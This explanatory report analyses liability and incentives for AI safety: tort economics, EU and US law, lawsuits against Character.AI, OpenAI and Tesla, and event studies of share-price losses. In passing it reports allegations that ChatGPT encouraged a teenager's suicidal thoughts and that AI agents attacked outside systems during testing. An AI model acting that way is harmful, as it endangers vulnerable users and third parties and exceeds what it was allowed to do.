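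Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, assumes that the developer would fail once it owed $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would disappear in the crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million and the developer's is $40 million. On the curve Baker uses to link spending to risk, the developer spends $13.3 million, but $35.2 million would be best for society. Spending the additional $22 million or so would prevent about $100 million of expected harm.

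The cap also distorts the choice between precautions, because it leaves a judgment-proof firm some reason to make a catastrophe less likely but hardly any to make it less severe. For example, emergency monitoring that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $4 trillion but would not reduce the developer's own losses, because either sum would bankrupt it.

Shavell found that limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. Suppose the company in the running example has just over $25 million available for damages. Under strict liability, it spends about $1.16 million on safety, because it would pay for only about a quarter of the harm. If a negligence rule instead sets due care at $4.32 million, the company spends the full amount, because meeting the standard frees it from liability and costs slightly less than falling short. With less than $25 million,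 it would spend too little under negligence as well. When harm exceeds a firm's assets, negligence may therefore work better than strict liability if the court is well informed when it sets the standard, but courts are least likely to be well informed about accidents that have never happened.

A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI firms share the damages that one of them cannot pay. This would give each firm a reason to watch its competitors and share safety techniques with them. The firms might also form a mutual insurance fund, as large American law firms have done. But a careful firm would have to pay for careless rivals it cannot control. Congress took a different approach to nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability for an accident to the most insurance it can obtain. This speeds compensation but, as Kierans and colleagues point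 out, doesn't limit the harm itself.

### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that matter when choosing between lawsuits and regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, how likely the firm is to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

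Lawsuits seem to make better use of knowledge than regulation does, and to cost less to run. A laboratory usually understands its own model better than an official does, and courts become involved only after harm, whereas a regulator also has to check firms that would never have caused any. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can take the latest technology into account in each case, and that companies find it harder to win over judges in fifty states than one agency. The risks that a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, or escapes being sued for it, favour regulation. Shavell concluded that neither system is enough on its own for most serious risks and that society should usually combine them.

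Liability suits everyday chatbot errors fairly well when the victim knows who harmed him and the sums are large enough to sue over. Regulation suits catastrophes and harms such as election interference, for which no particular person can claim damages. The argument that a firm knows its product's risks best is weaker for AI than for most products, since a laboratory may not know what its own model can do. Liability is also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment and that most settle first, so judges get few chances to explain what care they require.

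### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make an AI developer pay for a catastrophe before it happens. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he agreed with the host that it would be too late to sue if an AI system destroyed the world. He added that developers would die too, which gives them some reason to take care, but that they do not give the deaths of eight billion other people the weight they should.

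He proposes attaching the missing liability to smaller accidents. If a model does modest harm in a way that shows it could have done far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer ran. In Baker's example, the developer ignores $460 million of the $500 million expected loss. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $5 trillion attack also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident first. If the court added $46 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected payments would rise by the missing $460 million.

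American courts would not award that sum today. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award here is 4,600 times the ordinary damages. Legislation might remove the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional limit.

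The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance of the large attack were 1 in 100,000, the award would be ten times too high, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Developers might also learn to prevent or hide the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and would base the award on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that developers would gain most from precautions that reduce both. Even then, the scheme can't deter a catastrophe that would happen without a smaller accident first.

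### Dividing liability between developer and user

A doctor asks an AI system whether to operate, the system cites a study that does not exist in support of the operation, and the patient is harmed. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the doctor or the developer should pay. In their model, the developer first decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. The doctor, who cannot see how much the developer invested, then decides whether to buy the system and whether to check its advice. Checking takes effort and catches only some errors.

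If only the doctor is liable, she checks the advice when checking is worth the effort, and she operates only when the expected benefit justifies the risk. But the developer invests nothing in improving accuracy. Buyers cannot see the improvement, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer pays no damages.

Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, although it still invests less than would be best for society. Developer liability also tempts the doctor to follow the AI's advice unchecked, since the developer will pay for any harm. But a doctor who cares greatly about her reputation may avoid the AI, because she expects not to bother checking its advice and fears the embarrassment of an error.

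A liable developer may also invest less in accuracy as users get better at finding errors. Suppose 40% of such operations would do harm and each harmful one costs $1 million. Under De Chiara and colleagues' formulas, each additional percentage point of accuracy saves the developer $2,000 per use if nobody checks the advice, but only $400 if doctors check favourable advice and catch 80% of hallucinations.

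De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the user should be liable only when human checking is essential. Once the technology is accurate enough to need no checking, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves. They also consider a rule that shifts liability to the developer only if the doctor checked the advice. That rule further weakens the case for making the user liable, but a court would need evidence that the doctor checked.

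In Tsoy's model, a provider with no liability still invests, because deployers can see the investment before they negotiate the fee. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that making users alone liable can work perfectly if users can pay for the harm and observe how safe the product is. The case for developer liability is therefore strongest where buyers can't judge a model's safety or deployers are too poor to pay. Trustworthy outside audits would weaken the first reason by helping buyers judge safety.

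Even deployers that have to pay for harm may do too little checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that each deployer's checks also produce tools and knowledge that other deployers use without paying for them.

Legislatures can also let courts divide liability. Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act splits liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The percentages can matter a great deal when one defendant is bankrupt, because some states let the victim collect the whole award from any defendant who bears at least 51% of the fault. In those states, a laboratory found 50% responsible for $100 million of harm would pay $50 million, but at 51% it might have to pay the full $100 million.

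### The law in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm that a defect causes. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm built the underlying model. The developer of that model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

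The directive eases some problems of proof. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. Breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury also creates a presumption of defect. Compliance is only a minimum, because it does not generally protect the company from liability. The company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

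The directive has considerable limits. Victims can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They cannot recover money that an AI agent loses for them, so the directive does not help JPMorgan's customers. It does not cover discrimination either. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which may be a valuable defence for AI developers. If a member state misses the deadline, its residents generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

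A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting judges presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. In October 2026 the European Parliament's centrist parties split over reviving the idea, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability act, and one Green member wanted it to cover the development and testing of models. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

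*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for harm that occurs during testing, before a model goes on sale. The debate followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. The new directive is poorly suited to such harm because a manufacturer has a defence if it has not yet put the product on the market or into service. The victim would have to rely on national negligence law.

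### The law in the United States

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. A federal judge in Florida took a different view in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the app was defective, and it does not bind other courts.

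Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act could matter even more. This 1996 law protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. De Chiara and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law covers AI, because a model learns from other people's text but its developer's design and training produce the false statement. The case against protection seems stronger when the model invents something that appears nowhere in its sources. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, although the Supreme Court didn't decide the question. If Section 230 did cover a chatbot's answers, the internalised share from lawsuits over them would fall close to zero.

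Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. In autumn 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). At a hearing before the bill was introduced, Hawley said it would cover reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill would therefore add to a developer's incentive to invest in safety only if victims could still bring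 ordinary negligence claims under state law. At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360).

Other drafts would override state law. One by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would clearly threaten statutes such as SB 53, but less clearly block ordinary negligence suits, since negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI firms. A Senate draft combines a federal duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would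 let Washington block unsafe models*. Its effect on incentives would depend on whether injured people could sue for breach of the new duty and whether they kept their claims under state law.

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself abolish a state's negligence law. In September 2026 he announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". A victim could not sue for breach of a moral obligation, but could cite the commitments as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable care.

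## What AI lawsuits have cost so far

Since October 2024, American families have been suing chatbot makers over the death or injury of a user, but no jury appears to have decided such a case yet. The AI industry's largest known payment came from a dispute about pirated books. News reports often confuse the plaintiff's demand, the settlement, the jury's award and the amount the defendant finally pays, which can differ greatly.

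Filing a complaint costs little, and the plaintiff can ask for any sum. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the complaint. In deciding whether to do so, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true and considers only whether those facts would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. If a claim survives, the plaintiff still hasn't proved anything, but the claim is worth more in settlement talks because the defendant now has to hand over internal documents and may face a jury.

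### The suits against Character.AI

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a judge in Florida let claims about the app's design go ahead in her case. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, told the courts they had agreed to settle with these families. They did not disclose the terms.

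The families had a practical reason to sue Google. In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its two founders, who had left Google to start the company. Much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. Garcia's son had died that February, and she sued two months after the deal, so the owners had taken out most of the company's value before any court could order it to pay for harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also reaches beyond the company, naming both founders as defendants.

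### Did litigation bankrupt the company?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its cash shortage to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal bills contributed, but that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them.

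The company's accounts support that. Bot Mutiny cites figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by Koebler's employer, 404 Media. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, an average of about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even without legal fees. In 2024, computing alone cost $13.8 million a month, though the first suit did not come until October.

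Litigation may still have hurt the company in ways its accounts don't show as a legal cost. AI firms that lose money usually survive by raising more from investors, and an investor would have hesitated to rescue a company with open claims over harm to children. Pressure from families and regulators also led the company to restrict teenagers' use of the app, which probably reduced its revenue. The lawsuits therefore probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the company would have been in serious trouble without them.

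For the same reason, the fall in the company's value is a poor measure of what its safety failures cost. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but in December 2026 Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of just over $32 million, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

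### What remains for people with claims

The buyer does not take on responsibility for past harm. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company is seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's original $10 million contract required a court order stating that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. Such terms are common in bankruptcy sales and tend to raise the price because buyers want to avoid lawsuits. People with unpaid claims must instead seek payment from the sale proceeds.

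Character.AI may have little money left for people with injury claims. Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so that sale and the $20 million Disney deal would bring in $44.7 million. The company owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If it kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, it would use up more than $20 million between the filing and the planned closing on 31 December. Lenders with collateral and the professionals running the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary creditors, who normally include people with injury claims.

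This is an example of the judgment-proof problem arising without a trillion-dollar catastrophe. It weakens the argument that safety pays, because the firms with the weakest finances may have the least reason to invest in safety.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, so the case may test the misuse defence.

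Other families and users also sued. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 suits, and that courts had rejected attempts to use Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. Those rulings let cases continue without deciding fault, but they remove what could have been OpenAI's cheapest way to end the suits.

California has brought many of the cases together in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which one judge manages the preliminary work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tech Justice Law filed four more on 14 October 2026 and expects them to join. Because the cases are coordinated, a ruling that ChatGPT is a product for the purposes of design claims would help every plaintiff in the proceeding and immediately raise OpenAI's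 likely cost of settling all the cases, while a ruling for OpenAI would lower that cost just as quickly.

State governments are now suing too. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan puts the penalties Florida could seek in the billions of dollars. Personal liability might influence decisions more than a larger corporate fine, because the person who sets the release date would be risking his own money.

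Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, but they used the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Of all the claims in these suits, this one comes closest to addressing how much testing a laboratory should do before release.

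A state that sues over misleading statements has less to prove than a bereaved family, because it generally does not have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can also seek a penalty for each violation. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation, so if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges rarely impose penalties close to the maximum, but counting violations this way means that many small harms can add up to a large sum without a class action.

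These suits can encourage companies to say less as well as to improve safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states rely on OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more computing power, and on what it has admitted about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The states would have had less to cite if OpenAI had kept its pledge, but also if it had promised and disclosed less.

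### The cases with a known price

Tesla's case is the clearest example of a jury ordering a firm to pay for an accident involving AI. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone and went through a junction in Florida. His car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, which made its share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

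Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. The plaintiffs' case became stronger when their expert recovered crash data that Tesla said it did not have. A manager in Tesla's position estimating the cost of a failure in 2024 would have missed both the size of the award and the evidence behind it.

Anthropic agreed to pay far more over a claim unrelated to safety. In September 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copied, without proof of what the author lost. For 480,000 works, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. The authors could also sue as a class. Anthropic therefore had good reason to pay a large sum to avoid a small chance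 of ruin. It could have avoided the claim by buying the books.

Unlike copyright holders suing over piracy, people injured by a chatbot must prove their losses one by one, and their circumstances differ so much that judges may refuse to treat them as a class. This probably explains much of why piracy has cost an AI laboratory more than any known injury has.

Social media cases fall between the two. They concern the safety of children but mostly involve feeds and recommendation systems, not chatbots. Stan counts $375 million in jury awards in such cases by June 2026, most of it from a New Mexico verdict against Meta. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. Bernard and Hendrix see many of the same claims in the new suits against OpenAI, so those suits may be worth more than the short history of chatbot litigation suggests.

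Smaller cases have ranged from hundreds of dollars to tens of millions. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car struck her, and the company reportedly settled with her for $8 million to $12 million. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from online photographs, could not afford to pay the people in its database in cash, so it agreed to give them a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares.

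| Case | Does it concern safety? | Stage and sum | Defendant's size at the time | Sum relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | No, pirated books | Settled September 2025, $1.5bn, payable in instalments | Over $5bn annualised revenue | About 30% of a year's revenue |
| Privacy claims v. Clearview AI | No, privacy | Judge approved settlement March 2025, shares worth about $52m | Valued at about $225m | 23% of the company |
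| Benavides v. Tesla | Yes | Verdict August 2025, $243m; Tesla appealed | $97.7bn revenue (2024) | 0.25% of a year's revenue |
| Social media verdicts, chiefly v. Meta | Yes, but not chatbots | Verdicts by June 2026, $375m | $201bn revenue (Meta, 2025) | 0.19% of a year's revenue |
| Pedestrian v. Cruise | Yes | Settled, reportedly $8m–12m | $172bn revenue (General Motors, 2023) | Under 0.01% of a year's revenue |
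| Passenger v. Air Canada | Bad advice, no injury | Tribunal award February 2024, C$812 | C$22bn revenue (2023) | Next to nothing |
| Families v. Character.AI and Google | Yes | Settled January 2026, sum undisclosed | At most $64m a year (Character.AI's best month times 12) | Unknown |
| Raine and the coordinated cases v. OpenAI | Yes | Claims filed from August 2025 | About $13bn revenue (2025) | No known sum |
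| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | Yes, and data collection | Claims filed June and October 2026 | About $13bn revenue (2025) | No known sum |

The Tesla verdict is less than a day of Tesla's revenue, and the $375 million against Meta is less than a day of Meta's. An award as large as the Tesla verdict would be nearly four times the most that Character.AI could have earned in a year. It would be about 2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but 20 such awards would come to more than a third. A large AI firm's incentive to invest in safety therefore depends less on one very bad case than on whether plaintiffs keep bringing and winning similar ones.

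A payment can be compared with the cost of preventing it as well as with the firm's revenue. If $1 million of testing would have prevented a $10 million settlement, the testing would have been worth it even for General Motors. But a payment that is small relative to revenue is less likely to get the attention of the managers who decide on a release, and it doesn't threaten the firm's survival.

The Tesla award also shows that a firm can pay more than the value of the harm it causes. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules. Tesla's bill is many times that for one death and one serious injury. If most victims of similar accidents never sue, a few very large awards could still make the firm pay for roughly all the harm on average. No one has the data to say whether this happens with AI, and a firm that expects never to lose a trial won't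 act as if it will have to pay for all the harm it causes.

### Suits that threaten something other than damages for injury

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them if its share price falls when the truth comes out. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims by Tesla investors that the company had exaggerated the safety of its self-driving technology. Apple shareholders sued in June 2025 over the company's claims about when an AI version of its assistant, Siri, would be ready, but that case is not about safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in 2024 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

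Damages in a shareholder suit depend on how much a false statement inflated the share price and how many people bought at that price. They can therefore be very large even when users suffer little harm, and there are none if the company said nothing misleading, however badly users were hurt. A company that has never claimed its model is safe faces little risk from this kind of suit.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, but they can recover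 money a defendant took from them or get a court order telling the defendant to stop.

Such an order would cost a firm far more than any payment in the table, but a court seems unlikely to grant one. Suppose a halt would cost a firm $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is $100 million, which would pay for a lot of testing. But this risk gives the firm a reason to test only if the judge would spare a careful firm. If the plaintiffs win by arguing that nobody can build these models safely, careful firms would have to stop too.

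Litigation also exposes a company's records, which can harm the company well before a verdict. In May 2025, a court hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. In a lawsuit over safety, lawyers would ask for test results, staff warnings and messages about release dates. Documents from one case can lead to other lawsuits, so a defendant may pay to settle even when it expects to win.

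### Why so much of the bill is late or secret

More than six years passed between the crash in Florida and the verdict against Tesla. Garcia's case took just under two years from her son's death to the settlement, but only because it never reached trial. For a company that expects to earn 10% a year on its money, a $100 million payment due in six years costs about $56 million today. At 20%, which is closer to what investors in a young AI company might want, it costs about $33 million. The delay reduces the internalised share by the same proportion, even if the victim eventually recovers everything.

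Growth also makes an old claim easier for a company to pay. If revenue doubles each year, a claim equal to 30% of annual revenue at the time of the accident will be less than 1% of annual revenue five years later. Managers who expect that kind of growth may reasonably prefer to release a product now and settle claims later, provided the accident doesn't stop the growth.

Most settlements are private contracts with confidentiality clauses, so the court record shows only that the parties resolved the dispute. Uber settled with the family of Elaine Herzberg within two weeks of a self-driving test car killing her in 2018, and neither side disclosed the amount. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who died in a crash while using Autopilot, just before a trial in 2024, also for an undisclosed amount. A judge has to approve the terms of a class action settlement, so the values of the Anthropic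 and Clearview settlements are public. A judge normally has to approve a settlement with a child as well, but courts often seal the amounts.

Public companies' financial filings may not show what AI lawsuits cost them. Under the main US rule on disclosing legal proceedings, companies generally don't have to describe a damages suit if the claim is below 10% of their current assets, meaning cash and other assets they expect to turn into cash within a year. For Google's parent, Alphabet, that threshold was about $16 billion at the end of 2024. Accounting rules can require companies to disclose smaller losses, but only if they are material, and a payment that is very large for a family may not be material to Alphabet.

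Keeping settlement amounts secret weakens the incentive to invest in safety for everyone except the firm that paid. A rival deciding whether to spend another month testing a companion chatbot cannot look up what the January 2026 settlements cost, and neither can its insurer. Character.AI's bankruptcy may reveal part of the cost, because a bankrupt company must list its debts and its recent payments to creditors. If it still owed the families any of the settlement money in October, the amount should appear in those lists, unless the judge lets the company keep it sealed.

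## What AI failures do to share prices

A lawsuit over an AI failure can take years and end in a secret settlement, but investors usually react on the day they hear the news. If they expect the failure to cost the company money, they pay less for its shares. The fall in market value is their estimate of what the failure will cost the company's owners, including damages, fines, repairs and lost customers. It excludes harm that investors expect the victims to bear themselves.

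Share prices change every day for reasons unrelated to any failure. Economists estimate a failure's effect with an event study, which compares a share's return around the time of the news with the return expected without the news.

### How an event study works

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the version that expert witnesses use in shareholder suits. Researchers who study many failures at once take these steps:

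1. Find the day on which investors learned of each failure.
2. Estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using returns from before the news. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses about a year of them, ending two trading days before the event. A regression gives two numbers: β, the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and α, its average return on a day when the market doesn't move.
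3. For each day around the news, subtract the predicted return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return, AR = R − (α + β·Rₘ), where R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a short window, often the day of the news and the days on either side. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Average these totals over all the failures, and test whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

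Suppose a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero. On the day a newspaper reports that the company's AI system has failed, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4.2%. The predicted fall was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%. If the abnormal returns on the days before and after are +0.4% and −0.9%, the cumulative abnormal return is −3.5%, or a loss of $350 million for a company worth $10 billion.

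Researchers keep the window short because every extra day brings in unrelated news. They include the day before in case the news leaked, and the day after in case it came out after the market closed.

### How many failures it takes to see a loss

A share's abnormal returns are rarely zero, even in a week when nothing happens to the company. Suppose their standard deviation is 2% a day. Over three days it is √3 × 2%, or about 3.5%, rather than 6%, because some of the daily rises and falls cancel out. A failure that costs the company 1% of its value therefore can't be detected from a single event, since the price often moves three times as much without any failure.

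Averaging over many failures removes much of this noise. The typical error in the average, called the standard error, is 3.5% divided by the square root of the number of failures, if the failures are independent. Researchers usually call an average statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, because chance alone would produce a result that far from zero only about 5% of the time.

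| Number of independent failures | Standard error of the average | Smallest average loss that is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 120 | 0.32% | 0.6% |
| 776 | 0.12% | 0.24% |

With 120 failures, an average loss of 1% is more than three standard errors from zero and hard to dismiss as luck.

The problem is worst for the largest companies. An event study of one failure at a company worth $1 trillion could easily miss a 1 per cent fall in its value. That fall would be a loss of $10 billion, about 40 times the jury's award against Tesla.

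### What data breaches cost

Researchers have used this method for more than twenty years to study data breaches and other cyberattacks. These events resemble AI failures in that a technical weakness often harms customers as well as the firm. There are also many more of them to average.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Dewan and Ali, 2025) examined 776 cyberattacks on US listed firms between 2012 and 2022. The average firm lost $309 million of market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger when the attack was severe, when it was the firm's first, and when prominent outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered it.

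Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied the same years in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* and came to a more doubtful conclusion. They narrowed 106,248 news headlines to 167 incidents at 73 North American firms. The average three-day loss was 0.89% before adjustment, and 0.74% after adjusting for the market and for the usual differences in return by company size and between cheap and expensive shares. Earlier studies found losses of about the same size to be significant, but Maréchal and colleagues argue that those studies underestimated the noise.

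They show this with 126 of the incidents, at 48 firms, where the average loss was 0.84%. Dividing the loss by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 2.58, above the threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. They then correct the standard error in two ways.

One correction allows for the tendency of shares in similar firms to move together. Many firms in the sample are technology companies, so a bad week for the sector could look like the effect of several attacks, and the 126 incidents contain less information than 126 independent ones would. The correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. The correlation is only 0.012, but with 48 firms it still raises the standard error by about a quarter, which reduces the t-statistic to 2.10.

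The other correction matters more. News makes a share price swing more than usual in both directions, so a test based on ordinary days counts some of the extra swing as an effect of the attack. Maréchal and colleagues therefore measure how much returns varied around the incidents themselves. Their results imply a spread about 1.7 times the normal one, which lowers the t-statistic to 1.23, so a loss that large could easily be due to chance.

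The correction for correlated shares may be too strict here. It was designed mainly for events that hit many firms on the same day, and these attacks took place over almost nine years. But correcting only for the wider swings would reduce the t-statistic to about 1.5, so the average loss would still not be significant.

Cyberattacks may still cost shareholders money. On the corrected figures, the best estimate of the average effect is a loss of 0.84%, with a plausible range from a loss of about 2.2% to a gain of 0.5%. The larger sample in Dewan and Ali is better able to detect a loss of this size, but it needs the same allowance for wider swings in share prices.

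Maréchal and colleagues found the clearest effect for data breaches, an average loss of about 1.3%. This result is only weakly significant, and because they tested eleven types of incident, they could expect about one to look this strong by chance. They also highlight a 5.2% loss among healthcare firms, but its t-statistic is only 1.6.

Dollar losses need particular care because a few giant companies dominate the average. For data breaches, the average loss was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million. A random 1% movement in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion changes the total by $10 billion, as much as a hundred genuine losses of $100 million.

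If a company worth $10 billion expects an attack to reduce its value by 0.84%, or $84 million, then a precaution that lowers the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point is worth $840,000 a year to its shareholders. That would pay for a few more security staff, but would hardly cover the cost of delaying a major product by a month.

### Studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is probably the largest event study of AI failures, covering 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average. Small firms lost a larger percentage of their value than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones.

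A roughly fixed cost per failure would explain the difference between small and large firms. Losing $50 million takes 5% off a company worth $1 billion but 0.005% off one worth $1 trillion. Researchers therefore can't simply apply a percentage estimated from small deployers to Alphabet or Microsoft, which develop some of the most capable models.

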